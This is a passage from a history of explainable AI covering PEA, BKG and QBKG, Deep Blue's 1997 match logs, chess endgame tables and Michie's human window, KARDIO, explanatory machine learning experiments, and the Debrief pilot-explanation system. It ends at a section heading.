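The definition in this exchange was a reasonable choice given the planner's information about the user, but it still failed. Wallis and Shortliffe's program depended on having the right level for its user before it answered. PEA also used a model of the user, but it could recover when the model was incomplete or the explanation was unclear.

### Where the discussion stopped

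Moore and Paris list ten forms of question that PEA could answer. Five begin with "why", such as why it reached a conclusion or why it was using a particular method. Two are about how it achieves a goal, in general or in the present case. The other three are a request for the meaning of a concept, a request for the difference between two concepts, and "Huh?" If PEA misunderstood a bare "Why?", the user could therefore use one of the more specific forms. In the two printed exchanges, PEA does not show how it has interpreted the question, as MYCIN did.

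Moore and Paris were also working on an interface that would let users point with a mouse at the words they had not understood. This would give the planner more information than "Huh?", which it takes to refer to whatever it explained last.

The ten forms let users ask PEA to explain its advice further, but none lets them object to it. A programmer who thinks that SETF makes code harder to read, or that nobody will ever use a more general variable in this program, cannot tell PEA so and get a reply. Users also cannot ask what would change the recommendation or why PEA did not recommend something else.

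Like XPLAIN's answers, PEA's were largely faithful because they came from the record of the program's design. But the planner also chose reasons partly because the user was likely to accept them. In the printed exchange, it therefore gave a goal the user already had, and gave the more informative reason only in answer to the next question.

### Operators written by hand

By 1989 the planner's developers had written over 60 operators by hand. They also had to write rules for choosing between operators, for interpreting an ambiguous "Why?" and for recovering after "Huh?" Some operators were general enough to use in any subject, such as the one that informs the user of a fact and then, if necessary, persuades them that it is true. But the operator that compares SETQ with SETF works only if the recommended action is to replace one thing with another, so an adviser that recommended drug doses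 would need a different one. The developers needed these operators and rules in addition to the domain knowledge and plans that the Explainable Expert Systems framework already required.

The printed exchanges came from the working program, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they do not show how often PEA interpreted a follow-up correctly or whether a second explanation usually helped. Moore and Paris were adding the planner to two expert systems that they expected people to use in the field, and planned to evaluate it there. The project's final report includes no results from users, and describes PEA and two other systems as demonstration-size. One of the other two was a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks, built with the computer company DEC, and the other was meant to help cardiologists in intensive care at Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles.

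The German research institute DFKI used the planner as a basis for WIP, a system that planned presentations in more than one medium, and Moore used it in several tutoring programs at the University of Pittsburgh. This is good evidence that the method could be reused, but testing the explanations would have required people with real questions. Researchers could have given one group the full planner and another only its first answers, then compared how well each group understood the advice.

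### Language models in front of rules

Developers can now put a large language model between the user and a rule base or logical solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements. The language model translates the user's question into a formal query. The rule base or solver finds the answer and returns a record of how it got there, which the language model puts into ordinary English. This arrangement could replace much of what PEA's developers wrote by hand, including the patterns for recognising questions and the operators for arranging an answer.

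A version of PEA with a language model could also let users object to its recommendations. If a programmer said that the code would only ever use simple variables, the language model could turn this into a new fact, and the rule base could check whether the recommendation still held. The original PEA would have needed a specially written routine for this kind of question.

If the language model mistranslates the user's question, the rule base will correctly answer a question the user did not ask. If it mistranslates the answer, the user may get a reason that the rule base never used. For example, the record may show only that SETF is more general than SETQ, while the reply adds that SETF is faster. A programmer might well believe the added reason, especially beside the true one. PEA's planner could not add such a reason, because it had to find every fact in its knowledge base or design record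 before Penman put it into words.

Researchers can measure how often this happens by splitting each reply into separate claims and looking for each one in the record. They also have to decide which omissions matter. Leaving out a record-keeping step makes a reply easier to read, but leaving out a condition of the rule may mislead the user about when the advice applies. A program could do part of the checking by translating each claim back into a formal statement and comparing it with the record. But if the language model that wrote the reply also does this translation, it may repeat its original mistake and approve a claim that the record does not support.

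## QBKG, Deep Blue and reasons drawn from a numerical search

Checking an explanation against a program's record works only if the record contains reasons, as MYCIN's did. A record of a chess engine's search would contain only positions and numbers.

### The size of a proof by search

Suppose a chess program has 35 legal moves in every position and looks six moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Its search could end in 35<sup>6</sup> positions, or about 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip most of these. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the method in 1975. In the best case, where the program always examines the strongest move first, the number of final positions it must still examine is

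N = b<sup>⌈d/2⌉</sup> + b<sup>⌊d/2⌋</sup> − 1

where b is the number of legal moves, d is the depth, and the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in one term and down in the other. Here that gives

35<sup>3</sup> + 35<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749

The two large terms count the positions needed for the two halves of a proof. Suppose the program gives its move a score of +1. To prove that White can get at least +1, the program needs only one good move for White at each turn, but it has to consider every reply by Black. Black moves three times, which makes 35 × 35 × 35 positions. To prove that White can't get more than +1, the program needs one good reply for Black to every move by White, and White also moves three times. Both counts include the position at the end of the principal variation, so the formula subtracts 1. For Shannon's method with three moves and three replies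 to each, the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 of the nine positions.

The plant adviser needed three rules and three answers from the owner. Reading the chess proof at one position a second would take almost 24 hours, and the reader would then know only that the move scores best at this depth with this evaluation function. A rule is also general. The adviser's second rule covers every plant with waterlogged soil and yellow leaves, whereas the chess proof must cover each position separately, even if thousands are bad for the same reason.

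A contrastive question makes the proof shorter. If a player asks only why a particular alternative is no better than +1, the program needs one Black reply to each possible move at White's two remaining turns. That leaves 35<sup>2</sup> = 1,225 final positions, which is still too many to read. Engines usually print only the principal variation. It is easy to read but does not prove the claim, and a player who would have replied differently at any point has to ask again.

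### A backgammon program that did not search

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on backgammon, where searching ahead was impractical. Two dice can produce 21 different results, and a player can use each one in about 20 ways, so every further turn multiplies the number of positions by about 400. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) describes a program called BKG that did essentially no searching. It used an evaluation function to score the position after each legal move, then chose the move with the highest score. Its reasons for a move were therefore all in that function, which made them much easier to find.

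BKG was a strong player. In July 1979, version 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match in Monte Carlo. Berliner concluded from his own analysis that Villa was the better player. The program had somewhat better dice and made at least eight doubtful or bad plays, though only one came when it could do much harm. He estimated that a good intermediate player would win such a short match against a world-class opponent about a third of the time. But Berliner (1980) reports in *Computer Backgammon* that in the last game BKG made a play that surprised its own programmers and drew applause from the experts watching.

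The evaluation function had the form

V = A<sub>1</sub>F<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub> + … + A<sub>n</sub>F<sub>n</sub>

Each F measures a feature of the position, such as how well one side is blocking the other. Each A, which Berliner called an application coefficient, adjusts the importance of that feature to the situation. It changes slowly from move to move and might depend on how far the game has progressed.

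Berliner chose slow changes because sharp boundaries had made his earlier programs play badly. He gave an example from chess, where a king should usually stay in a corner during the middle game and move to the centre in the endgame. A program might switch from one rule to the other when a certain number of pieces have left the board. If its king is badly placed for an endgame, it may avoid a sensible exchange to stay on the favourable side of the boundary. Berliner called this the blemish effect. Gradually increasing the importance of a central king removes the boundary. Versions of BKG built this way scored about 60% of the points against the best earlier version, which Berliner considered a large margin in a game with so much luck.

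Replacing sharp boundaries with gradual coefficients improved BKG's play but removed conditions that an explanation could have cited. For example, a chess program with a sharp boundary for the endgame can explain that it moved its king to the centre because the endgame had begun. If the program used gradual coefficients instead, its record would show only that a feature counted for slightly more than it did a move earlier.

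### How QBKG turned differences into words

*The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes QBKG, a program that produced critical analyses of possible moves in a wide variety of backgammon positions. It organized the same kind of knowledge as BKG into a hierarchy, with broad components such as blocking at the top and the particular features that formed them below. To explain why one move was better than another, it compared the two component by component, dropped differences too small to matter, and put the rest into words.

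In backgammon, players race their men around the board. An opponent can hit a man that stands alone and send it back to the start, but can't land on a point held by two or more men. A row of such points forms a blockade. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that move A extends a blockade but leaves a man alone, and that move B brings that man to safety.

| Component | Move A | Move B | Difference |
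|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | +16 |
| Safety from being hit | 0.5 × −12 = −6 | 0.5 × −2 = −1 | −5 |
| Strength of the home board | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | +1 |
| Position in the race | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **9** | **+12** |

The race is the same for both moves because they use the same dice. If the program ignores differences below 3, describes those from 3 to 10 as slight and larger ones as great, it can explain that A is better because it builds a much stronger blockade, although it leaves the men slightly less safe. If the user asks for more detail, the program can examine the parts of the blockade component. If 14 of the 16 points come from the blockade's length and only 2 from its location, the program would mention the length.

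This contrastive explanation is largely faithful because it uses the same numbers that decided the move. Without such a comparison, people tend to supply their own reasons. In the last game against Villa, after an unlucky roll, BKG made a move that abandoned a defensive plan and prepared to run. Berliner wrote that the program "realized" the plan was useless without a good home board. Professional players who were present approved of the move, and Berliner's reason may well be correct, but BKG had only compared scores. Listing the differences between the score components would show whether the home board decided the move.

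Describing differences in words brings back the boundaries that Berliner had removed from the evaluation function. With the thresholds above, a difference of 9.9 is slight and one of 10.1 is great. This does not harm the program's play, because it chooses the move before the words, but two nearly identical positions may get noticeably different explanations. Small differences can also add up. If six components each favoured A by 2 points, A would again be 12 points better, but every difference would fall below the threshold. The program could truthfully answer that A was better overall, but would have no single reason to give.

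The other limits come from BKG's knowledge. Berliner acknowledged that the program did not use a strong model of backgammon. Apart from some precomputed tables for the end of the game, it relied entirely on finely tuned rules of thumb. An explanation built from these rules could include the large weight given to a blockade, but not the reason for that weight. Berliner could test a judgement by having the program play out the same position many times. If a move won more often, that was evidence that it was good, but it did not explain why.

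QBKG's method would be harder to use in chess. After a search, the scores for two moves come from positions that may be a dozen moves ahead, on different lines of play. The program could compare the components of those scores if it had kept them, but a user would also need to know why play should lead to those positions.

### What Deep Blue could report

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, kept very little of this information. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how one processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to 29 others. These searched a little further and passed their positions to 480 specially built chess chips, which searched the last few moves and evaluated the results. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, from a piece on a particular square to complicated features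 of king safety, and added up the patterns' values.

To keep the hardware simple, each search on the chips normally tested only whether a position's score was above or below a given number. If the main program needed the exact score, it had to repeat the search with different numbers until it had narrowed the score down. The result was still only a total, as with Shannon's formula.

In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every possibility to an average depth of about 12 moves, again counting each side separately. The formula gives a minimum of about 3.7 billion final positions for that depth and 35 legal moves. Campbell and colleagues measured an average speed of 126 million positions a second during the match, which comes to about 23 billion positions in three minutes. The machine also followed forcing lines much further. When the team later ran a smaller version on a position from the second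 game, they estimated that some lines were between 29 and 39 moves deep.

### The second game

Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, in which he defended a blocked position of a kind that computers were thought to handle badly. By White's 36th move, Deep Blue could bring its queen to b6 and win two pawns. In notes included in ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that most programs, including Fritz and Hiarcs, would take the pawns. Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns instead, and on its next move put its bishop on e4.

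Kasparov found this inexplicable. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that after the third game he told the audience that only the top players in the world could have found the bishop move. He had also resigned in a position where he could have forced a draw by repeated checks, and he could not see how a machine capable of the bishop move could have allowed that. He suggested that human players might have been choosing some of the moves.

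Schaeffer and Plaat, who worked on game-playing programs, thought the answer was obvious to a programmer. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, compared with its usual three. Its first choice was to move the queen to b6, but the score for that move fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the pawns. The bishop move kept the advantage without this drawback. All of this was within Deep Blue's search depth, but the draw at the end of the game was a few moves beyond it.

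Their account fits how Deep Blue managed its time. Campbell and colleagues explain that it normally stopped searching at a target time, but continued if the score of its best move had dropped by 15 points or more, or looked likely to drop. Chess writers place the decision at different moves. Schaeffer and Plaat describe the queen move as the alternative to the bishop move, while Nunn discusses it one move earlier, before the exchange of pawns. A chess column in The Independent noted at the time that the queen could have gone to b6 on either move.

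Some evidence suggests that a computer could have made these moves unaided. In a forum post in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, Corbit quotes Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty. Hyatt recalled that after 24-hour searches, one version of Crafty chose the pawn exchange and another chose the queen move, depending on how each weighed king safety against a pawn. He was recalling this years later, but his account makes it less likely that the choice required a person.

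### The dispute over the logs

Kasparov asked IBM for a printout of Deep Blue's logs, especially for the second game. According to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the time, IBM officials agreed to place a copy with a neutral party, but Kasparov kept asking for the printout. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the IBM team, said the machine had received no human help during the games. In the same news report, Kasparov said of the missed draw, "I still don't understand how the machine couldn't see that."

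According to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*, IBM later released Deep Blue's logs in raw form and in a cleaned-up version. The cleaned-up version made the important parts easier to read: the search depth, number of positions examined, evaluation and main line of play for each move.

Such a log can help to answer Kasparov's question about cheating. If it shows the score for one move falling during the search and another move replacing it, that is how a program normally decides. But a log from the machine's owner is only as trustworthy as the owner, so it was important for a neutral party to have a copy. Running the machine again might not have settled the matter either. Deep Blue's processors worked in parallel, and small differences in timing could change a search, so it might not choose the same move twice.

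The log is much less help to someone who wants to understand the bishop move. Nunn's notes explain that if White takes the pawns, Black pushes a pawn to e4, which opens the way for the black queen and gives Black active play. A white bishop on e4 blocks that pawn. A strong player could work this out from the lines in the log, but would have to supply the idea of blocking the pawn, because the log contains only moves and numbers.

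The evaluation in the log is also a single number for the whole position, so it doesn't show which features contributed to it. Campbell and colleagues write that one feature was critically important in the second game. A rook is normally worth less when one of its own pawns stands in front of it. If that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file, since the capture might open the file. In this game, Deep Blue had lined up both rooks behind such a pawn. A player could have learned something from seeing this feature in the log.

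Even a complete and faithful record of all 23 billion positions, with the value of every pattern in each, would not have shown Kasparov why the bishop belonged on e4. Someone would still have had to find the few positions that mattered, notice what they had in common and describe it in terms a chess player knows. Kasparov supplied his own description when he wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". His description is plausible, but in Schaeffer and Plaat's account, Deep Blue had searched far enough ahead to reach positions where the score fell.

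### The move that may have been a bug

Some years later, another puzzling move received an explanation. Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue was losing and moved a rook to d1. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and Deep Blue's team resigned. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists the moves. Giving check with the same rook would have made the game last longer, and ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* gives more than a dozen further moves of that line.

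Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, attributed the rook move to a bug. His account appeared in Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* in 2012, and he repeated it to Foo (2014) in the radio interview *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched at the last second and played a random one. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. His theory was that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine, and so did not look for the draw in the second game, assuming the machine would not have allowed one.

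The bug is fairly well sourced because Campbell, who helped build the machine, described the fault himself, though about 15 years after the match. Accounts such as Coldewey's *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* and Boyd's radio piece (2015) rely on Silver's book, so they add no independent support. In a forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt doubted that anyone would program an engine to choose a random move. That is a good objection to some retellings, but Campbell described a fault, not a deliberate design.

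The evidence that the bug affected Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell told Foo that he didn't know whether his theory was true. Kasparov replied through his spokesman, Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and the move had not affected him. Greengard agreed that Kasparov had given the machine too much credit by the end of the second game, but thought this was because it had avoided his trap. Foo's programme also wrongly describes the six-game match as the best of five.

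If Campbell is right, the rook move had no chess reason, and any strategic explanation would have been false. Even a bare log could have helped if it recorded both the move the search preferred and the move the machine played, because Kasparov's team would have seen that the two did not match.

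## Chess endgame tables and play that experts could not learn

Deep Blue had to estimate the value of any position that it could not search to the end. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can instead work out the result of every possible position in advance and store the results in an endgame table. A program that uses such a table never throws away a win, but the table contains no reasons for the program's moves.

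### Working backwards from checkmate

The program that builds the table starts from checkmates and works backwards. Suppose White has a king and queen against Black's king. Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row, so c6 is in the third column and sixth row.

| Step | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
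| 1 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | White mates in 1 (queen to d7) |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | White mates in 1 (queen to b7) |
| 3 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | White mates in 1 after any move |
| 4 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | White mates in 2 (king to c6) |

The program marks a position as won for White if White is to move and at least one move leads to a position already marked as won, or if Black is to move and every legal move leads to one. At step 3, Black's king can go only to b8 or d8, and the program has already marked both resulting positions. The program repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and those left unmarked are draws.

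A player would move the king to c6 because there it guards the three squares in front of Black's king and will protect the queen when it gives mate on b7 or d7. The program never used this idea. It found that the move leads to a marked position and stored the number of moves to mate. If a user asks why the king should go to c6, the only faithful answer is that White then mates in two and no other move is faster.

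The table works very well for some other questions. A user can find out what would happen if Black's king stood elsewhere by looking up another entry, and can compare any two moves by the length of the win. But the user can't look up what is wrong with the slower move, because the table contains only numbers.

Tables also grow quickly as pieces are added. The ending of king and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 different positions if rotations and reflections of the board count as the same position, and each extra piece multiplies that number by about 60. Since 2018, researchers have had complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. These tables cover about 424 trillion positions, including some in which the win takes more than 500 moves.

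### Walter Browne's two games

Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories made an early table for king and queen against king and rook. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, recalls that Thompson presented it at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing the ending, so he had the computer work out all four million positions. Chess players had known since the 18th century that the queen should win, and thought the win was fairly easy.

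In the same year, Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to prove it. Jansen describes the conditions in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (1992). Browne had the queen, and Thompson's chess program Belle defended with the rook, taking its moves from the table. The starting position was one of the hardest, in which White needs 31 moves against perfect defence. Browne had two hours and 50 moves. A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

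Browne stopped after 45 moves, when he could no longer win in time. He prepared intensively for a week, then tried again from almost the same position, rotated on the board. He won on the 50th move.

Jansen later compared both games with the table. He counted a move as a mistake if it made the shortest win longer.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Moves Browne made | 45 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 12 | 12 |
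| Moves lost through mistakes | 23 | 19 |
| Average loss per move | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The win took 31 moves with perfect play and the limit was 50, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win in time. In the first game he wasted 23, so even perfect play from the point where he stopped would have taken him to move 54. In the second game he wasted exactly 19.

Jansen doubted that Browne had learned the ending in a week. The two games ran a similar course until about move 31. In the second, Browne then reached a repeating pattern of moves that happened to be the best way to win, and Jansen thought he was perhaps slightly lucky to get it.

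### Why the ending had looked easy

Jansen also examined 24 games between masters that had reached this ending. The player with the queen won every game, despite making a mistake on about a third of their moves, and each move set them back by 0.72 moves on average. The wins seem to support the old view that the ending was easy to win, but against the table, these players would have taken about four times as long as necessary to win.

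They won because their opponents played badly too. The players with the rook lost an average of 0.83 moves per move, slightly more than the winners did, so the games ended a little sooner than they would have with perfect play on both sides. Players who judged the ending by its results could not see this until they had the table as an independent standard.

Most of the difficulty was in the middle of the ending. When the win was eight or fewer moves away, the masters' mistakes dropped sharply, probably because they could calculate the rest. Between about 7 and 15 moves from the win, they lost roughly as much ground as they gained on average. Endgame books helped little there. The analysis that Jansen checked was mostly correct up to a depth of about ten moves, but the few lines for deeper positions contained serious errors.

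The table also had no information about which positions people find hard. Its defence always prolonged the game as much as possible against a perfect opponent. Jansen wrote a program that sometimes chose an objectively worse defence that led to positions where people were more likely to make mistakes. His human subjects made larger errors on average against this program than against a standard one.

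People eventually turned some of the table into advice. In *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, John Nunn, the grandmaster who wrote the notes on Deep Blue's bishop move, divided the ending into four phases. White first drives Black's king to the edge, then breaks the defences with Black's rook on the fourth, third and second rows from that edge, in that order. In a key position of the third phase, White has to move the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. The table contains this move but no explanation for it. Nunn explains that the move leaves the rook with no safe square on its row, so Black has to move the king, and the queen can then switch to the other side of the board with check.

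This method doesn't always win in the fewest moves, but a person can remember it. It still isn't easy to use. In 2006, the grandmaster Alexander Morozevich had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko and made a careless king move that let Jakovenko force a stalemate.

### John Roycroft and the two bishops

Browne had a week to prepare, and Michie and Ivan Bratko, a Slovenian AI researcher, wanted to know whether an expert could master an ending with much more study and use of the table. They worked with John Roycroft, an English authority on endgame studies, which are composed positions with a difficult winning or drawing line.

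They chose two bishops against a knight, for which Thompson had computed a table in the early 1980s. Chess theory had held that the knight's side could often draw by reaching a certain defensive position near a corner. The table showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though winning can take up to 66 moves. No player had ever known how to do this, so Roycroft had no teacher or reliable book to learn from.

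Roycroft could study lines of perfect play and look up any position he liked. He then tried to win test positions against the table. He learned a good deal about the ending but did not master it. He was only one person, and a scholar of the endgame rather than a grandmaster, so a stronger player might have got further. But he was unusually patient and knowledgeable, and the table was always correct. The table gave him only moves and distances, so he had to invent the ideas that connected them himself.

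A later game shows that people could get practical help from computer analysis of the same ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game at the 1992 Linares tournament in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman studied publications on the computer's analysis before they resumed, and won. His task was easier than Roycroft's because he only had to prepare for positions that could arise from that one game. People had also already selected and written up the material he used, much as researchers later selected positions from AlphaZero's play for grandmasters to study. Tables had otherwise had little effect on how grandmasters played, according to the same article.

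### The human window

Michie attributed these difficulties to limits on how much people can store and how fast they can calculate. He argued that a person can understand a program's method only if it stays within both limits, and he called the range of such methods the human window.

The table for queen against rook is outside the window because it demands too much memory. A person playing from it would recall each entry and do almost no calculation. But memorizing its four million positions would take almost four years, even for someone who learned one every ten seconds for eight hours a day and forgot nothing. A person could instead remember only the rules of chess and work out each win from the beginning. That takes very little memory, but it may mean looking 31 moves ahead, which is far too much calculation. Deep Blue's search of 23 billion positions was also outside the window because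 it required too much calculation.

A good set of rules falls between these extremes. MYCIN had roughly 400 rules, while Thompson's table had about 10,000 times as many entries. A physician could read a rule in a few seconds and check it against a patient without much calculation. Nunn's four phases are an even smaller set, but they leave the player to calculate the details.

The trade-off between memory and time also matters to a well-known argument by the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces good Chinese replies by following a book of instructions, and argued that a computer running a program understands no more than this person does. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino analyse chess endings and argue on quantitative grounds that Searle's example is not relevant to Turing's general test of intelligence, in which a judge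 converses with a machine. They argue that its equivalent does apply to a test that covers only one chess ending. Someone with Thompson's table could play queen against rook perfectly without understanding the moves. Van Emden and Vellino think the human window hints at what a program's internal representations would have to be like before we could consider them equivalent to human thought.

A small method can still be hard to understand. In the early 1980s, Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned to classify positions with a rook against a knight. It produced decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. They were correct, fast, and far smaller than a table, but chess experts could not make sense of them. ID3 ordered the questions by how well they separated the examples, which had little to do with how a player thinks about the position. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie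 in Edinburgh, addressed this by having an expert divide the problem into smaller ones that players already had names for. The program then learned a short rule for each. Fitting within the window is therefore only a minimum requirement, and a method's steps must also match ideas the reader already has.

### Rules for the heart that nobody had written

Experts had difficulty stating their rules, so Michie proposed using induction, in which a program works out the rules from examples of the experts' decisions. He thought computers could even produce knowledge that no expert had.

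In his favourite kind of case, a computer generated the examples too. Bratko, Igor Mozetič and Nada Lavrač built KARDIO, a system that diagnosed heart rhythm disorders from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Textbooks described single disorders well, but a patient can have several at once, and nobody had systematically listed what the combinations look like.

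The team began with a model of the heart's electrical system. The model described, in words rather than measurements, how impulses arise in one part of the heart and travel to others, and what happens when a part fails. A program then ran the model for every physically possible combination of disorders and recorded the ECGs that could result. It found 2,419 combinations and 140,966 ECG descriptions.

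Like an endgame table, this list was complete, at least as far as the model was correct, but at about five megabytes it was far too long for anyone to learn. The team then used induction to compress it into rules that linked features of the ECG to disorders. The rules took up a few tens of kilobytes, less than 1% of the original size. Some rules closely matched the descriptions in medical textbooks, while others were more complicated than anything in the textbooks.

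KARDIO is good evidence that a program can write a compact set of rules for something experts had never fully described. Its rules could also be justified, unlike rules learned from an endgame table. A physician who doubted one could use the model to trace the impulse through the heart, much as XPLAIN used its domain model to explain why calcium mattered. But the medical reasons came from the people who built the heart model, and induction supplied the compact form. The rules' compactness also does not show that physicians who studied them would read ECGs any better.

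### A machine that has to teach

Researchers usually judged a learning program by whether its information became more accurate, more extensive, or cheaper or faster to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) argued that they should also consider whether a user could understand that information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the three grades of machine learning that he defined in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols, as ID3 did. An ultra-strong learner can teach a person what it has learned.

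*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that, for a program to earn the highest grade, a person must perform better after its lesson than someone who has studied the same data alone. The paper suggests that researchers had neglected people's understanding of programs because it was harder to measure than accuracy, which favoured statistical methods. Michie's test makes understanding measurable too. It is harder to pass than Ye and Johnson's auditing experiment, in which explanations only had to change what auditors believed, because a persuasive explanation that taught nothing would fail Michie's test.

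The first report of a program that met Michie's condition came 30 years later, in 2018. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a method that learns if-then rules about how things are related. Their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly to new cases when given the definition that the program had learned from such examples. This meets the condition, but a person can follow a definition step by step without being able to explain it or adapt it to another problem.

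In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then looked for cases in which a machine's lesson makes people perform worse. They needed a game that was simple enough to analyse but unfamiliar to people, so as well as noughts and crosses they used a disguised version of it, the Island Game. The nine squares become nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to the rows of the usual board, and the resources to its columns and diagonals. A later study, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explains that the two games are mathematically the same.

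All participants first answered questions about positions they could win in a given number of moves. One group then trained on example positions with pictures and written explanations based on rules a program had learned. For a win in one move, the explanation would advise finding a resource you already hold two of and taking the third. The other group trained on similar positions without explanations. Both groups then took a second test like the first.

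The explanations helped in some cases and harmed in others. Ai and colleagues accounted for this with what they called a cognitive window. The rule must be simple enough for a person to take in, and following it must require less mental work than solving the problem without it. Participants did significantly better than those who had trained alone when their explanations met both conditions, and significantly worse when they didn't. A correct explanation can therefore leave someone worse off, possibly because they give up a method that works for them to try one they can't carry out.

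This is the best experimental support for Michie's idea of a window, and it makes the idea more precise. Michie set his limits by what people can remember and calculate in general, while Ai and colleagues compared a rule with the method a person would otherwise use. By that comparison, an explanation can fail for an easy problem because the person didn't need it. The games were tiny, though, and one with nine territories is far simpler than Roycroft's two-bishop endgame.

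*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people learned better when they met simpler concepts before more complex ones, and that explanations for one task could help with the next. A table of positions has no such order, so Roycroft had to decide what to study first before he knew which parts of the ending were simple.

The 2025 study had a large language model put the learned rules into English, whereas earlier experiments had used explanations that researchers prepared by hand. The explanations were meant to teach people how to choose the most informative test. To find a fault in an electric circuit, for example, a person should choose the test that splits the remaining possibilities into the most equal groups. Judges, most of them language models, rated these explanations above both the hand-prepared ones and those a language model wrote without the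 learned rules. But when people used them to learn, their performance did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that such thorough explanations may have overwhelmed people on fairly simple problems. Muggleton co-wrote all four studies, so none of them is an independent check on the others.

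## Full Spectrum Command and game characters that answer questions

After a training exercise, soldiers hold an after-action review to work out what happened, why, and how they could have done better. Instructors often play the enemy and join the review to explain what they were trying to do. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) point out in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* that trainees lose this explanation when a computer controls the other side. The simulation can replay the battle and count the casualties, but trainees can't ask its soldiers for their view. Several projects at the University of Southern California tried to build simulated characters that could answer trainees' questions.

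### Replaying a pilot's decision

The first such system was Debrief, which explained the actions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes a mission in which the pilot spots an unknown aircraft on radar. An early-warning plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot destroys it with a missile. Debrief then prints a summary of the mission, with lines such as "I started using my weapons". The user can select a line and ask why the pilot took that action or held that belief.

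TacAir-Soar ran on rules, so Debrief could have printed a rule trace. But over 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, and many dealt with programming details. Debrief instead re-created the decision:

1. During the mission, it recorded each decision that a developer had marked as worth explaining, along with any facts that had changed since the last one.
2. When the user asked about a decision, it rebuilt the situation and ran the pilot's decision-making again, disconnected from the simulator, to check that the pilot made the same choice.
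3. It removed one fact and ran the decision again. If the pilot now chose something else, that fact had mattered.
4. It repeated this for the other facts.

To explain the decision to use weapons, Debrief reran it seven times with altered situations. The facts that mattered included that the aircraft was hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had chosen an interception path. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances. If the user asked why the pilot believed the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief cited the electronic identification of the aircraft and the confirmation from the early-warning plane. It saved the results of its reruns, so it needed fewer to explain similar decisions later.

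These explanations were largely faithful because Debrief tested the code that had made the decision, but they could be incomplete. Johnson acknowledged that Debrief might not detect a reason that consisted of something being absent. Removing one fact at a time can also hide reasons when any one of them would have been enough. If either of two enemy aircraft would have made the pilot turn away, removing just one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither appears to matter. Debrief also could not explain why the rules of engagement required a confirmed identification.

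US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it, but gives no figures. The pilots often wanted to question a statement within an explanation, so Johnson added questions about beliefs.

### Questioning a platoon after the mission

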